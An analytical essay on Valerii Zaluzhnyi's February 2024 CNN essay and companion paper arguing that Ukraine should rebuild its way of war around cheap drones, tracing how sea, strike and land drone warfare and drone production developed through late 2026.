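# Valerii Zaluzhnyi's February 2024 CNN essay on drones and the redesign of war

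## What Zaluzhnyi wrote, and when

Valerii Zaluzhnyi is a Ukrainian general who commanded his country's armed forces from July 2021 until President Volodymyr Zelenskyy dismissed him on 8 February 2024. A week before the dismissal, on 1 February, the American broadcaster CNN published his opinion essay of about 1,000 words, *Ukraine’s army chief*. In it he argued that Ukraine should rebuild its way of fighting around cheap unmanned systems, which are air, land or sea vehicles with no crew aboard, usually steered by a person at a distance. The same day, the Ukrainian armed forces published the seven-page paper that the essay condenses, *On the Modern Design of Military Operations in the Russo-Ukrainian War*. The paper makes the same case but includes much that the essay leaves out.

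Zelenskyy named Zaluzhnyi ambassador to the United Kingdom a month after dismissing him as commander-in-chief, according to AP's *Ukrainian president says dismissed commander to become new UK ambassador* (2024), and issued the formal decree on 9 May, according to Interfax-Ukraine (2024). Zaluzhnyi still held the post on 1 December 2026, when Багровий profiled him for a Ukrainian news site in *Залужний* (2026). He is reportedly willing to stand in the next presidential election once the situation allows one, according to Euronews' *Ukraine’s former commander-in-chief to run for president, reports say* (2026). Many see him as Zelenskyy's main rival, which may affect how each man describes the other.

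### A stalled front and a quarrel over soldiers

Zaluzhnyi's essay followed the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive. Ukrainian forces attacked in the south, hoping to reach the coast about 70 kilometres away, but advanced about 20 kilometres. In *Ukraine must adapt to a reduction in Western military aid*, CNN's analysis of the essay, Carey attributed the failure to deep Russian minefields, heavy artillery fire and the rapid spread of FPV drones. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through its camera and often flies into the target. So many flew over the front that attackers could hardly approach unseen. Positional warfare followed, in which the front line hardly moves although both sides keep attacking. Zaluzhnyi called it a stalemate in a November 2023 interview, and Zelenskyy's office answered that such talk only helped Russia.

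Help from abroad was also shrinking. The United States had failed to agree a new package of military aid, and events in the Middle East had drawn attention away from Ukraine since October. On the day the essay appeared, the European Union approved 50 billion euros of financial support for Ukraine for 2024 to 2027. Its foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, also admitted that it would miss its promise of a million artillery shells by March. It had delivered 330,000 and expected to reach 524,000 by then. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, February 1, 2024*, a daily report by Bailey, Wolkov and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington, covers both announcements.

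Conscription was another source of tension between the general and the president. Carey describes Zaluzhnyi as calling for up to half a million draftees while political leaders hesitated, but the record is a little less clear. The defence ministry had proposed in December 2023 to mobilise 450,000 to 500,000 people. Zaluzhnyi said that month that the military command had made no formal request, though the General Staff did think Ukraine needed that many to form new units and replace the losses it expected in 2024. Neither side seems to have wanted to take responsibility for the figure. By early February a bill lowering the age of mobilisation was going through parliament, and the head of training for the ground forces, Viktor Nikoliuk, expected it to let the army train up to 500,000 more troops, as Kasapoğlu (2024) of the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, reported.

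The press was already reporting rumours of Zaluzhnyi's dismissal when CNN received his essay. A source told CNN that he could be dismissed within days.

### The Economist paper of November 2023

Zaluzhnyi had explained the deadlock at the front three months earlier in *Modern Positional Warfare and How to Win in It*, the paper behind his November article in the Economist. He attributed it to parity between the two armies in five areas: air power, minefields, counter-battery fire, reserves and electronic warfare. He wrote that a long war of this kind helps Russia by giving it time to rebuild and enlarge its forces.

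Ukraine had entered the full-scale war with 120 tactical aircraft, only 40 of them usable. Russia still had the stronger air force in late 2023, but Ukrainian air defences kept its pilots at long range, and drones had taken over much of their work. Russian minefields on the most important axes were 15 to 20 kilometres deep. Reconnaissance drones monitored them and directed fire at clearing teams, and if a team got through, Russian launchers scattered new mines from a distance. Ukraine's mines hindered Russian attacks in much the same way. Ukraine at first had the advantage in counter-battery fire, which means finding and hitting the enemy's guns, because it had Western precision shells. Then Russian jamming disrupted the shells' satellite guidance, and Ukraine used a large part of its stock of rockets for the American HIMARS launcher against artillery to restore rough parity.

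Neither side could build up enough reserves, the fresh troops an army needs to exploit a success. Russia had almost three times as many people to call up, but Vladimir Putin feared the effect of a general mobilisation before an election, and his army could train and equip only a limited number. Ukraine's training grounds were within range of Russian missiles, its soldiers had few chances to rotate out of the front line, and gaps in the law let people avoid service. The fifth area was electronic warfare, which means using radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's communications, navigation and drones, and defending against the same methods. Russia had adopted about 60 types of modern equipment, while about 65 per cent of the types of jamming station Ukraine had at the start of the war were Soviet-made, but Zaluzhnyi judged that Ukraine had since practically caught up.

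"Parity" is a loose word here, because Russia was clearly ahead in aircraft and people by Zaluzhnyi's own figures. In all five cases, neither army could use what it had to advance.

He proposed a long list of devices and reforms as a way out. Large numbers of cheap decoys and attack drones would overload Russian air defences, and hunter drones with nets would catch Russian drones. Engineers would use the jet engines of scrapped aircraft to blast a path through surface mines. He also wanted a state register of everyone liable for service and a "single information environment" for commanders. He added that the new methods only complemented the missiles, guns and ammunition that partners supplied and did not lessen their role.

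On that last point his view had changed a great deal by February. He still argued that a positional war favours Russia and that new technology offers the way out, and he still put air superiority first. But he now relied mainly on drones, which in November had been one tool among dozens, and he wrote in the full paper that the old means were "increasingly a dream" for Ukraine's forces. He also stopped treating manpower as a problem with remedies, such as the register and a larger reserve, and instead described it as a condition that Ukraine had to fight under, proposing no new way of raising soldiers.

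### The argument of the CNN essay

Zaluzhnyi opens the CNN essay by writing that the idea of victory has not changed since the Second World War. It still means destroying the enemy and capturing or liberating territory. But he argues that technology, politics at home and abroad, and the economy shape each war differently, and that a commander's greatest challenge is to understand how in good time. Each war therefore needs its own strategy. He describes the spread of unmanned systems as a central driver of the war in Ukraine.

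He then sets out Ukraine's constraints. Allies are reducing their support because of their own political tensions. Their stocks of missiles, interceptors and artillery ammunition are running out, partly because of a global shortage of the propellant charges used to fire shells. Russia may provoke conflicts elsewhere to distract them further. Sanctions are too weak to stop Russia's arms industry, so Russia can pursue a war of attrition. Russia can also mobilise far more people, while Ukraine's state institutions cannot bring its army up to strength "without the use of unpopular measures". Within Ukraine, poor regulation and a partly monopolised arms industry hold back ammunition production and deepen the country's dependence on its allies.

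The remark about state institutions is striking because Zaluzhnyi was still the serving commander and published it abroad in the week when people expected his president to dismiss him. Carey took it as a complaint about Kyiv's reluctance to back a larger draft, which seems right.

Zaluzhnyi concludes from these limits that "perhaps the number one priority" is mastering an arsenal of relatively cheap unmanned vehicles and other technology. Drones already let commanders watch the battlefield in real time, day and night, and continuously correct their fire, which makes accurate strikes possible at the front and far behind it. Operators control the drones remotely, so fewer soldiers are in danger. The army can rely less on heavy equipment, though he adds that it still needs some. It can also launch sudden mass strikes on infrastructure and communications hubs without expensive missiles or manned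 aircraft. He thus offers drones as a substitute for what Ukraine lacks. He expects Russia to look for defences and try to regain the initiative, so he also wants constant work on protection.

Zaluzhnyi writes that new tools require new kinds of operation, which commanders should run under a single concept and plan. Some would have non-combat aims, such as isolating the enemy, damaging its economy or wearing down its morale. He sets Ukraine three tasks for 2024: create a system to supply its forces with high-tech equipment, introduce a new philosophy of training and warfare that accounts for scarcity, and master the new capabilities as soon as possible. He thinks Ukraine could build the supply system, "a completely new state system of technological rearmament", in five months.

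### What the full paper adds

The full paper runs in the same order, sometimes almost sentence for sentence, in stiffer English. Some of the differences are substantial, though.

The CNN essay calls drones and other advanced weapons "the best way" for Ukraine to avoid being drawn into a positional war, while the full paper calls them "almost the only tool" for getting out of one. CNN's wording suggests that Ukraine could still avoid such a war and had other ways to do so. The full paper treats Ukraine as already caught in one, which fits better with Zaluzhnyi's description in November of a war already turning positional. Its claim is also stronger and easier for events to refute.

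On doctrine, an army's agreed written principles for how it organises and fights, the CNN essay is more radical than the full paper. In the essay, Zaluzhnyi calls for a "wholesale redesign of battlefield operations" and an end to stereotypical thinking. In the full paper, he writes that Ukraine cannot fully reject its existing doctrines, which will keep changing and taking on new content, and that the principles of operational art "will remain unchanged". Operational art is the planning of campaigns and major operations, the level between national strategy and the tactics of a single fight. He was therefore proposing new means for mostly old purposes, a smaller change than CNN's headline, "The design of war has changed", suggests.

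The full paper also defines success, which the CNN essay does not. Zaluzhnyi defines the result of hostilities as the conditions under which the enemy will refuse further aggression. In the Economist paper, he had written that Ukraine had no choice but to restore its 1991 borders by military force. This may be only a change of emphasis, but the newer definition does not specify where the front line would be when Russia gives up.

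CNN's version also lacks Zaluzhnyi's claim that unmanned systems let Ukraine, which has hardly any warships, defeat Russian ships and submarines across almost the whole theatre. He had fresh evidence for this claim, at least. Bailey and colleagues reported that Ukrainian sea drones sank the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets* near Crimea on the night before publication.

The full paper centers on a scheme for planning operations. Zaluzhnyi argues that classic planning was usually linear and followed templates. He wants planners to start from "decisive conditions", which an operation must bring about to succeed, and work backwards. Each condition breaks down into operational tasks, each task requires certain effects, and commanders choose whatever assets will create those effects. As an invented example, the condition might be that the enemy cannot move, and one task might be to close a supply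 road. The effect would be that trucks stop using the road, and the asset could be a few drone crews, where an older plan would have used artillery or a raiding party.

He names five decisive conditions:

- absolute superiority in the air, above all at the altitudes useful for strikes, reconnaissance and supply
- an enemy who can neither attack nor defend
- more mobility for Ukrainian troops and none for Russian ones
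- safe access to certain lines and control of important ground
- an enemy who cannot recover a lost position or strengthen his effort

Zaluzhnyi concedes that the five conditions look conservative and classical at first glance, and a staff officer of 1944 would have recognised them all. What is new is how an army achieves them. They are also very demanding for a country with the shortages he describes. Neither side had won absolute air superiority in two years of war. He does not rank the conditions or estimate the forces that any of them would require.

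Four of the ten operations are supporting operations, which make the desired effects possible. He writes that Ukraine's forces are already mastering these four. The other six produce the effects directly. He doesn't define any of the ten, so the explanations below are inferences from the names and, for the "digital field", from the single information environment he had asked for in November.

| Operation in the full paper | In plain words | In the CNN essay? |
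| --- | --- | --- |
| Supporting: digital field creation | Building the networks and shared data that give sensors, commanders and weapons one common picture | Yes |
| Supporting: control of the radio-electronic situation | Keeping Ukraine's own radio links and navigation working while disrupting Russia's | Yes |
| Supporting: combined attack by drones and cyber assets | Striking from the air and through computer networks at once | Yes |
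| Supporting: logistics | Treating supply as an operation in its own right | No |
| Reducing the enemy's economic capabilities | Hitting what pays for and feeds the war, such as fuel plants or factories | Yes |
| Complete isolation and attrition | Cutting a force off and wearing it down | Yes |
| Robotic search and strike | Sending machines to find targets and attack them | No |
| Robotic control of a crisis area | Using machines to watch and hold a threatened stretch of ground | No |
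| Psychological operation by attack assets | Choosing strikes for their effect on morale | Yes |
| Contactless technological defence | Holding a line with remote weapons, so that few soldiers meet the attackers | No |

Zaluzhnyi does not mention robots in the CNN essay, and he does not mention artificial intelligence or autonomous weapons in either the essay or the full paper. He stresses the advantage of remote control by a person, and "robotic" in the full paper may mean only that. He discussed autonomy publicly later, for example in a February 2026 speech on "autonomous and semi-autonomous robotic systems", according to Chatham House's *Ukrainian ambassador Valerii Zaluzhnyi says future wars will require ‘technological alliances’* (2026).

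### The first week

Early readers interpreted the essay differently, depending partly on which version they read. At CNN, Carey read it mainly as a political piece. He saw in it a growing sense that Ukraine's fate was in its own hands, and he thought remote-controlled drones would appeal to a society reluctant to put large numbers of young people directly in danger. He also saw no sign that Zaluzhnyi had changed his mind about the stalemate.

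Stars and Stripes, a newspaper that covers the American military, reported on 2 February that Ukraine's survival could hinge on a shift to drones. Its reporter described a seven-page essay that focused heavily on producing more of them, but production takes up very little of the full paper. The article's quotations come from CNN's version. The reporter also wrote that it was not clear whether a disagreement over strategy lay behind the quarrel in Kyiv.

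The Institute for the Study of War worked from the full paper and followed it most closely. Bailey and colleagues called it an overarching strategy to seize the initiative and keep it across the whole theatre. They judged that the five conditions, if Ukraine achieved them, would make significant offensive and defensive operations possible. Their summary reverses cause and effect in the paper's seventh constraint, which is absent from the CNN essay. In the paper, the future course of the war is uncertain because allies find it hard to set priorities for their support. The institute's summary gives that uncertainty as the reason for the allies' difficulty. The paper's English is clumsy enough here that the institute's version may be what Zaluzhnyi meant.

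At the Hudson Institute, Kasapoğlu presented the essay on 7 February as a plan to break the stalemate, but he read more into it than it contains. He credited Zaluzhnyi with wanting "human-machine teaming", in which soldiers and machines work as a unit, and with wanting to isolate Moscow in the international financial system. The full paper includes robotic operations and an operation of "complete isolation and attrition", but nothing about teaming or finance.

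The next day Zelenskyy replaced Zaluzhnyi with Colonel General Oleksandr Syrskyi. In his address *Starting today, a new management team takes over the leadership*, Zelenskyy (2024) said the change was about the management of the army and "certainly not about politics". He also said Ukraine had failed to achieve its goals on land in 2023. According to AP, he wanted leaders who were "convinced of victory", which sounds like a reply to the talk of stalemate.

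Zelenskyy did not mention the essay, but parts of the address read like an answer to it. He demanded a realistic, detailed plan for 2024, whereas the full paper set out three tasks without giving figures for forces or costs. On manpower, his emphasis differed from the General Staff's. He said that almost a million people were already serving but most had not felt the front line as the fighting minority had, so the army needed a different approach to rotation as well as to mobilisation. The two men appear to agree on technology. Zelenskyy wanted an army that was "much more technologically advanced", and he complained that drones were stuck in warehouses while the defenders of Avdiivka, an embattled city in the east, waited for them. He also confirmed that Ukraine was creating a separate branch of its armed forces for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which did not yet have a commander.

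## Drones in place of soldiers, and the attempt to end positional warfare

Zaluzhnyi's case for drones rests on four claims. He does not set them out in a row in either text, but together they run like this:

1. Drones give commanders constant observation of the battlefield and accurate strikes on what they see.
2. Ukraine can then control the air at low altitude and stop Russian troops from moving.
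3. It needs fewer soldiers and fewer heavy weapons at the front.
4. The front can move again, in Ukraine's favour.

Zaluzhnyi argues for using drones to improve observation and accuracy, and he had good grounds, since Ukrainian units already used them this way. He also argues that an army would need fewer soldiers because a remote operator is harder to kill. But an army could lose fewer people and still need just as many to hold its line.

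The other claims are mostly assumptions. *On the Modern Design of Military Operations in the Russo-Ukrainian War* lists control of low-altitude airspace as the first decisive condition, but Zaluzhnyi does not explain how cheap drones would win that control from an enemy who also has them, or who would advance and occupy the ground. He expects Russia to adapt, but does not ask what happens to the front when both armies have these weapons in large numbers. Most of the argument's later problems come from this omission.

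### At sea

The argument works best at sea, where nobody has to hold ground. Ukraine's sea drones are small uncrewed boats, packed with explosives and steered remotely. They sank the corvette *Ivanovets* on the night before CNN published the essay, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* on 14 February 2024 and the patrol ship *Sergei Kotov* on 5 March. By then Russia had moved most of its larger warships from Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, to Novorossiysk on its own coast.

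In December 2025, Ukraine's security service said that an underwater drone had hit a submarine in Novorossiysk harbour, though Russia denied any damage. In its review of December 2025, the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, described a Black Sea drone campaign against targets ranging from submarines to the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry Russian oil despite sanctions. Zaluzhnyi's claim that drones could defeat submarines as well as surface ships seemed a stretch in February 2024 but looks more plausible now.

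However, he was partly describing a success Ukraine already had. Six days before the essay appeared, the military analysts Kofman, Lee and Massicot (2024) wrote in *Hold, Build, and Strike*, their proposed strategy, that Kyiv held the initiative in the northern Black Sea. Missiles had also contributed to this success. In *A technological war of attrition and how to win it*, a foreword he wrote in autumn 2024, Zaluzhnyi credits Ukrainian Neptune missiles with helping to destroy the fleet's flagship.

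Driving ships away also did not recover any land. Kofman and his co-authors doubted that Russian positions in the south would collapse without a sustained Ukrainian ground campaign, even if Ukraine cut the bridge from Russia to Crimea.

### Strikes on Russia's economy

Zaluzhnyi also expected drones to deliver sudden mass strikes on infrastructure without expensive missiles. Ukraine was doing this on a considerable scale by mid-2025. The Snake Island Institute listed July strikes that disrupted two critical oil facilities, five chemical plants and three radio factories, as well as attacks on plants that make drones and warheads.

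The campaign grew in 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) describes serious damage at the Baltic oil ports of Primorsk and Ust-Luga and four large attacks on the Tuapse terminal between 16 April and 2 May. At a pumping station near Perm, 1,500 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, six of ten storage tanks burned down. Reuters estimated that the strikes made Russia cut oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April, the steepest monthly fall since the Covid pandemic. Russia's oil revenue still rose from a year earlier because the war in Iran had pushed up prices and the United States had temporarily waived some sanctions.

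By late autumn the strikes were causing fuel shortages for Russian drivers. According to Hill (2026), in *Ukraine Update*, a newsletter on the war, Ukraine hit 60 targets inside Russia in October, 20 of them in the oil and gas industry, even though it paused attacks on oil for two weeks at President Trump's request. In November it hit 58, including 29 oil and gas targets. Hill reports that 90 per cent of Russian filling stations had fuel at the start of November and that only 46 per cent were free of shortages at the end. I would be cautious with those numbers because they may not measure the same thing, and Hill also quotes a Ukrainian figure of 11 per cent of stations short of petrol. Diesel matters more to the army, and supplies of it still met demand.

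The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, found that only about 10 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones reach their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Ukrainian planners compensate by choosing sites that lack air defence or where a small hit can start a large fire. Russia has too many scattered targets to protect them all, but those it does protect remain hard to hit.

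Zaluzhnyi was broadly right that cheap drones could do much of what missiles do, although Ukraine has kept using missiles alongside them, as in its raid on Moscow on 17 May 2026. The effect of such strikes on the front is harder to find, because a country can lose a lot of oil income before its infantry stops attacking.

### The land front

On land, the claim about observation and accuracy has held up very well. The Australian Army Research Centre attributes 60 to 70 per cent of Russia's damaged and destroyed equipment to small drones, along with about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties. It also says they provide 86 per cent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive. The Kyiv Independent gives the same casualty figure in mid-2026.

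These shares overstate what drones added, at least a little. Ukraine was very short of shells in early 2024, so drones did some killing that artillery would otherwise have done. A drone may also finish off a vehicle that a mine has already stopped. Still, both armies have organised everything they do around avoiding drones, because drones cause most of their casualties.

The deadly zone now extends far behind the front line. Ukrainians use the term "middle strike" for attacks 20 to 200 kilometres behind it, which suggests that short-range drones dominate roughly the first 20 kilometres on each side. The danger is lower farther back, but it remains. In May 2026, Ukraine's Azov Corps released footage of its Hornet drones, which cost about $5,000 each, targeting supply vehicles on highways around Mariupol, up to 160 kilometres behind the line.

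This has made Russian troop movements slower and more expensive but has not stopped them, as the second claim requires. Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War found geolocated evidence of 41 medium-range strikes in January 2026, 61 in February and 115 in March, and judged that they had impeded Russian advances across the theatre. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia used to keep its depots and command posts 60 to 80 kilometres from the front and had moved them back to 100 or 120, sometimes into Russia itself. He also said that some Russian units had cut their diesel use by up to a fifth.

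Zaluzhnyi called for depriving the enemy of all mobility, but trucks still get through. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted in August 2025 that neither side's drones could carry enough explosive to destroy a bridge or a highway, and that they could only pick off individual vehicles on the supply roads.

Ukraine has also gained only partial control of the air at low altitude. Its interceptor drones, which ram or blow up other drones in flight, have brought down thousands of Russian reconnaissance drones and badly hampered Russian surveillance. They also accounted for about 30 per cent of the attack drones Ukraine downed during the mass raid of 13 and 14 May 2026, according to an adviser to the defence minister. A Sting interceptor costs around $2,300, while the Russian Shahed-type drones it destroys cost at least $35,000 each. This is probably the closest either army has come to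 the superiority Zaluzhnyi wanted, but Russian drones still fly over the front every day.

### Why the defender gains more

Russian and Ukrainian FPV drones can destroy a truck equally well, but whichever army is attacking is more exposed to them. It has to gather troops, move them forward and keep them supplied as they advance, all in view of the enemy's cameras, while the defender can wait under cover.

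An invented example shows how quickly the risk adds up. Suppose an assault depends on a mine-clearing vehicle that has to drive 15 kilometres to reach the minefield. If drones have a 10 per cent chance of stopping it in each kilometre, it has about a 21 per cent chance of arriving. Sending two vehicles raises the chance that at least one arrives to only about 37 per cent, and these odds cover only the drive, not the mine clearing. Defenders already in their dugouts avoid this risk because they don't have to make the journey.

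RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, from October 2025, describes this problem in practice. An attack needs tanks, infantry, engineers and artillery together, and long-range weapons can knock out one essential part before the force reaches the line. Massing troops in one sector doesn't solve this, because defenders in neighbouring sectors can fire into the same fight without moving. Re: Russia, a research and analysis project, similarly attributes Russia's slow progress in 2025 to drones, which controlled the lower airspace so completely that neither side could gather a large force unseen.

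The most detailed account comes from Kagan, Kagan and colleagues (2024), in *Ukraine and the Problem of Restoring Maneuver in Contemporary War*, published in August by the Institute for the Study of War. They consider how an army might restore manoeuvre, meaning the ability to break through a defended line and move quickly into the space behind it. They see the "tactical reconnaissance strike complex" as the main obstacle. In this system, reconnaissance drones find a target and artillery, aircraft or FPV drones destroy it, with support from electronic warfare. Drones are therefore central to the deadlock, but they cause it together with older weapons.

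Kagan and colleagues do not think the defender's advantage is permanent. Each army keeps changing its drones, software and jamming, sometimes every two or three weeks, so gaps keep opening in the other's defence. An attacker could prepare several new advantages, use them all at once and advance before the enemy adapts. They recommend linking many fairly small advances and attacking where Russia holds its line thinly or where a Russian offensive has just run out of strength. But they found no case in the war of an army turning such a gap into an operationally significant breakthrough.

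In August 2024, just after the paper was finished, Ukraine attacked Russia's Kursk region. The border was weakly defended and the attack came as a surprise, so Ukraine took about a thousand square kilometres within weeks, but it lost nearly all of that by the following spring. Armies could evidently still advance where the enemy had not prepared, but sustaining an advance was very hard.

### Zaluzhnyi's revised diagnosis

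Zaluzhnyi had reached a similar view by autumn 2024. In his foreword to a book by the Ukrainian journalist Roman Romaniuk, he compares the war since 2023 to the stalemate of the First World War and names at least two technological causes. Electronic warfare had blocked most guided munitions, and the saturation of the battlefield with reconnaissance and strike drones had made movement across it "impossible". In February, about eight months earlier, he had presented unmanned systems as almost the only tool for escaping positional warfare.

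He still saw drones as a remedy, and predicted that attack and defence would return to parity within two years. Interceptor drones and lasers would blind the enemy's reconnaissance, and new kinds of navigation and communication would reduce the effect of jamming. Most importantly, cheaper attack drones with longer range would kill or cut off the defenders of a strongpoint, so that troops could walk into practically empty positions. This describes how drones would lead to captured ground, which the February essay had not done.

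Zaluzhnyi doubted that either side would make much use of parity if it returned. Large offensives need reserves of people and equipment, and he thought neither Ukraine nor Russia could build them up, given their shrinking populations and strained economies. He expected a long war of attrition, which the first side to run out of people, weapons or money would lose, with more and more attacks on power stations, transport and industry. The forecast is so hedged that it fits the front of late 2026 whether parity never returned or returned when the armies lacked the people to exploit it.

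I think Zaluzhnyi's strategy changed more than his diagnosis. In February, he looked to drones to save Ukraine from a war of attrition that favoured Russia. By autumn, he believed that technology was creating ideal conditions for such a war, and that Ukraine's main and perhaps only path to victory was to become better at fighting it, through national resilience and technologies that offset Russia's size.

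### Can drones replace soldiers?

Kofman and colleagues had argued before the essay appeared that drones could not replace soldiers. They supported making far more drones, but only as a partial answer to the shortage of shells. They attributed the end of the 2023 counteroffensive to infantry losses, which had forced commanders to form assault groups from artillerymen and other specialists. In their view, Ukraine needed younger soldiers, regular rotation and better-trained staffs, which drones could not supply, and long-range strikes could not replace a major ground offensive.

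They also warned against expecting more firepower alone to reopen the front. Ukraine fired about 225,000 shells a month in the summer of 2023, more than Russia did, and still failed to break through. Kagan and colleagues similarly called more soldiers and equipment necessary but not sufficient. In their view, Ukraine had to fix its mobilisation and change how it planned campaigns, even if it adopted new technology.

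Ukraine took some of the "unpopular measures" that Zaluzhnyi had mentioned. In early February 2024, parliament gave initial approval to a mobilisation bill. The Conversation reported that the bill would lower the conscription age from 27 to 25, introduce electronic call-up notices and punish evasion more severely. Zelenskyy signed the lower age into law on 2 April. Parliament passed the wider mobilisation law on 11 April, and it took effect on 18 May.

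The improvement was not enough, and Kagan and colleagues described it by August as slow and limited. In January 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, the incoming defence minister, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities wanted some two million people for avoiding the draft. Zaluzhnyi's premise that Ukraine would have to fight short of soldiers has therefore held up, even though the state did part of what he thought it would not do.

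Ukraine has held anyway, which is the best reply to the critics. Re: Russia estimates that Russia took 4,000 to 5,000 square kilometres in 2025, less than 1 per cent of Ukraine, and that more than 400,000 of its soldiers were killed or wounded, or roughly 100 for each square kilometre. In April 2026 the figure was about 250, based on the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of casualties and the monitoring group DeepState's count of territory. Ukraine has an interest in high figures for Russian losses, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but Russia was clearly losing more soldiers for each square kilometre it took. Michael Carpenter, a former American ambassador, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's unmanned systems and the concepts behind them had cancelled out Russia's larger population.

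That seems too strong. Rob Lee, one of Kofman's co-authors, told the same newspaper that Russia had closed the gap in drones for a while in 2025, which partly explained its advances that year. Ukraine recovered in 2026 partly because Russian units lost access to the Starlink satellite network and Russia failed to recruit enough drone pilots. The advantage could shift again. Infantry also remain at the front, in smaller numbers and under worse conditions, because Ukraine needs soldiers in a village to hold it, even when drones can keep the enemy out.

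### Whether the front is moving again

By autumn 2026 Russia had begun to lose ground. Its forces seized or consolidated about 140 square kilometres in October and lost 167, their second monthly net loss in a row, according to the *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) by Critical Threats and the Institute for the Study of War. Ukraine's General Staff put Russian casualties that month at 54,400, the highest monthly total of the war until then. Ukraine had also completed Operation Vivaldi near Lyman, which frustrated a Russian attempt to surround the fortified cities of Donetsk region, according to Cole's *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* (2026).

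Analysts disagree about whether Russia gained or lost ground in November. The Black Bird Group, which tracks the war, found that Russian-held territory shrank by 88 square kilometres that month and by 257 over three months (Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The Institute for the Study of War calculated a net Russian gain of just under 20 square kilometres (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*). The disagreement matters less than it sounds, because a change of 88 square kilometres along a front of nearly 1,000 kilometres moves the line by an average of about 90 metres.

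Jomini of the West's weekly analysis of the front, *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (2026), estimated an 80 to 95 per cent chance that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. In the last week of November, however, Ukraine made no gains, and Russia took ground north of Kharkiv and on both axes of its main effort. Positional warfare had not ended, though drones had helped make Russia, rather than Ukraine, the side that was failing to advance. Ukraine's gains came largely from counterattacks on worn-out Russian forces, much as Kagan and colleagues had recommended two years earlier.

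## The five-month plan for technological rearmament

Zaluzhnyi wanted the state to reorganise itself to supply the drones, the crews and the money. In *On the Modern Design of Military Operations in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, he divides this "completely new state system of technological rearmament" into six parts:

1. development and scientific support
2. production and maintenance
3. training and the sharing of combat experience
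4. the use of forces
5. flexible financing
6. logistics

He barely describes them. He writes that each would probably need its own study and that the whole system should be flexible about who takes part, how the state pays them and what they make.

Zaluzhnyi thought Ukraine could build the system, "with the required volume of production", in up to five months. He based the estimate on the views of Ukraine's partners and on what the country already had: drones in regular use, working designs, a command system and two years of experience. Ukraine would use the time to draw up tables of organisation, which list a unit's posts and equipment, then to fill the posts, train people, build infrastructure and supply lines, and write doctrine.

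An army could carry out almost all of this plan on its own authority. The five-month estimate doesn't include time to expand factories, find parts abroad or change the law, although Zaluzhnyi had named regulation as one of Ukraine's problems. He also doesn't say how many drones were "required", what they would cost or who would run the system, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success on 1 July 2024, five months after publication. Within a week of publishing the essay, he lost the authority to carry out the plan.

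### Development, and what Ukraine had already started

Parts of the system were older than the essay. OSW's *Game of drones* (2025), a study by a Warsaw research centre, dates the army's first drone assault companies to early 2023. It also counts 132 new aircraft manufacturers that year, most of them in the drone business, up from 41 in 2022. Brave1, a government programme that gives grants to defence start-ups and connects them with the military, began in April 2023. In December 2023, Zelenskyy promised a million drones for 2024. Zaluzhnyi commanded the armed forces throughout 2023, so he may deserve some credit for the new units, but his essay did not cause any of these developments.

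Development was probably the most advanced of the plan's six parts in February 2024, but Ukraine did not always choose the right things to develop. According to OSW, Ukrainian forces had drones steered through a fibre-optic cable in 2023 but dropped them in favour of models guided by artificial intelligence. Russia used cable drones in large numbers from early 2025, and Ukraine had to catch up.

Zaluzhnyi soon sounded less confident. On 22 July 2024, three weeks after the five months ended, he told a London conference that neither Russia nor Ukraine was likely to master the technological revolution alone, according to RUSI's *West risks a Third World War unless it improves weapons* (2024). Interfax-Ukraine reported that he was later still asking the state for a national strategy for defence technology, more software specialists and a way to obtain microchips.

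In Kyiv on 5 November 2026, a deputy defence minister, manufacturers and volunteers discussed similar gaps. The news site LB.ua (2026) reported that the industry lacked threat forecasting, transparent rules and long-term contracts. In its summary of the discussion, LB.ua also noted that Ukraine often responds to new Russian weapons only after they have begun to cause trouble.

### Production

Ukrainian officials and journalists often mix up what factories made, what they could make and what the government hoped they would make. The table lists these separately.

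| Year | Drones of all types produced | FPV drones delivered to the armed forces | Government target, all types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 800,000 | – | – |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | about 1.2 million | 1 million |
| 2025 | at least 4 million | 3 million | – |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million (analysts' mid-year estimate) | – | 7 million, later 10 million |

The output figures up to 2025 come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026), and OSW gives the same number for 2024. Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025) reports defence minister Denys Shmyhal's announcement of the 3 million FPV drone deliveries, almost two and a half times the previous year's. The 2026 estimate and the higher target both come from TechRadar.

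The figure for 2023 is the least certain. In September 2024, then defence minister Rustem Umierov expected Ukraine to produce about 1.4 million drones that year, "almost ten times" the 2023 output, according to Euromaidan Press (2024). That would put 2023 at roughly 140,000, though Umierov may have been counting only some kinds of drone, or only those the state bought. He also said that 2024 output had already passed a million, so Ukraine met the target it had set before the essay months early.

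The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026) puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, across more than 160 companies. That is more than two and a half times what the armed forces received in 2025, though some of the capacity is presumably new. Capacity also exceeded planned purchases in 2024, when Umierov said that industry could make several million drones a year and that the ministry would buy just over one million.

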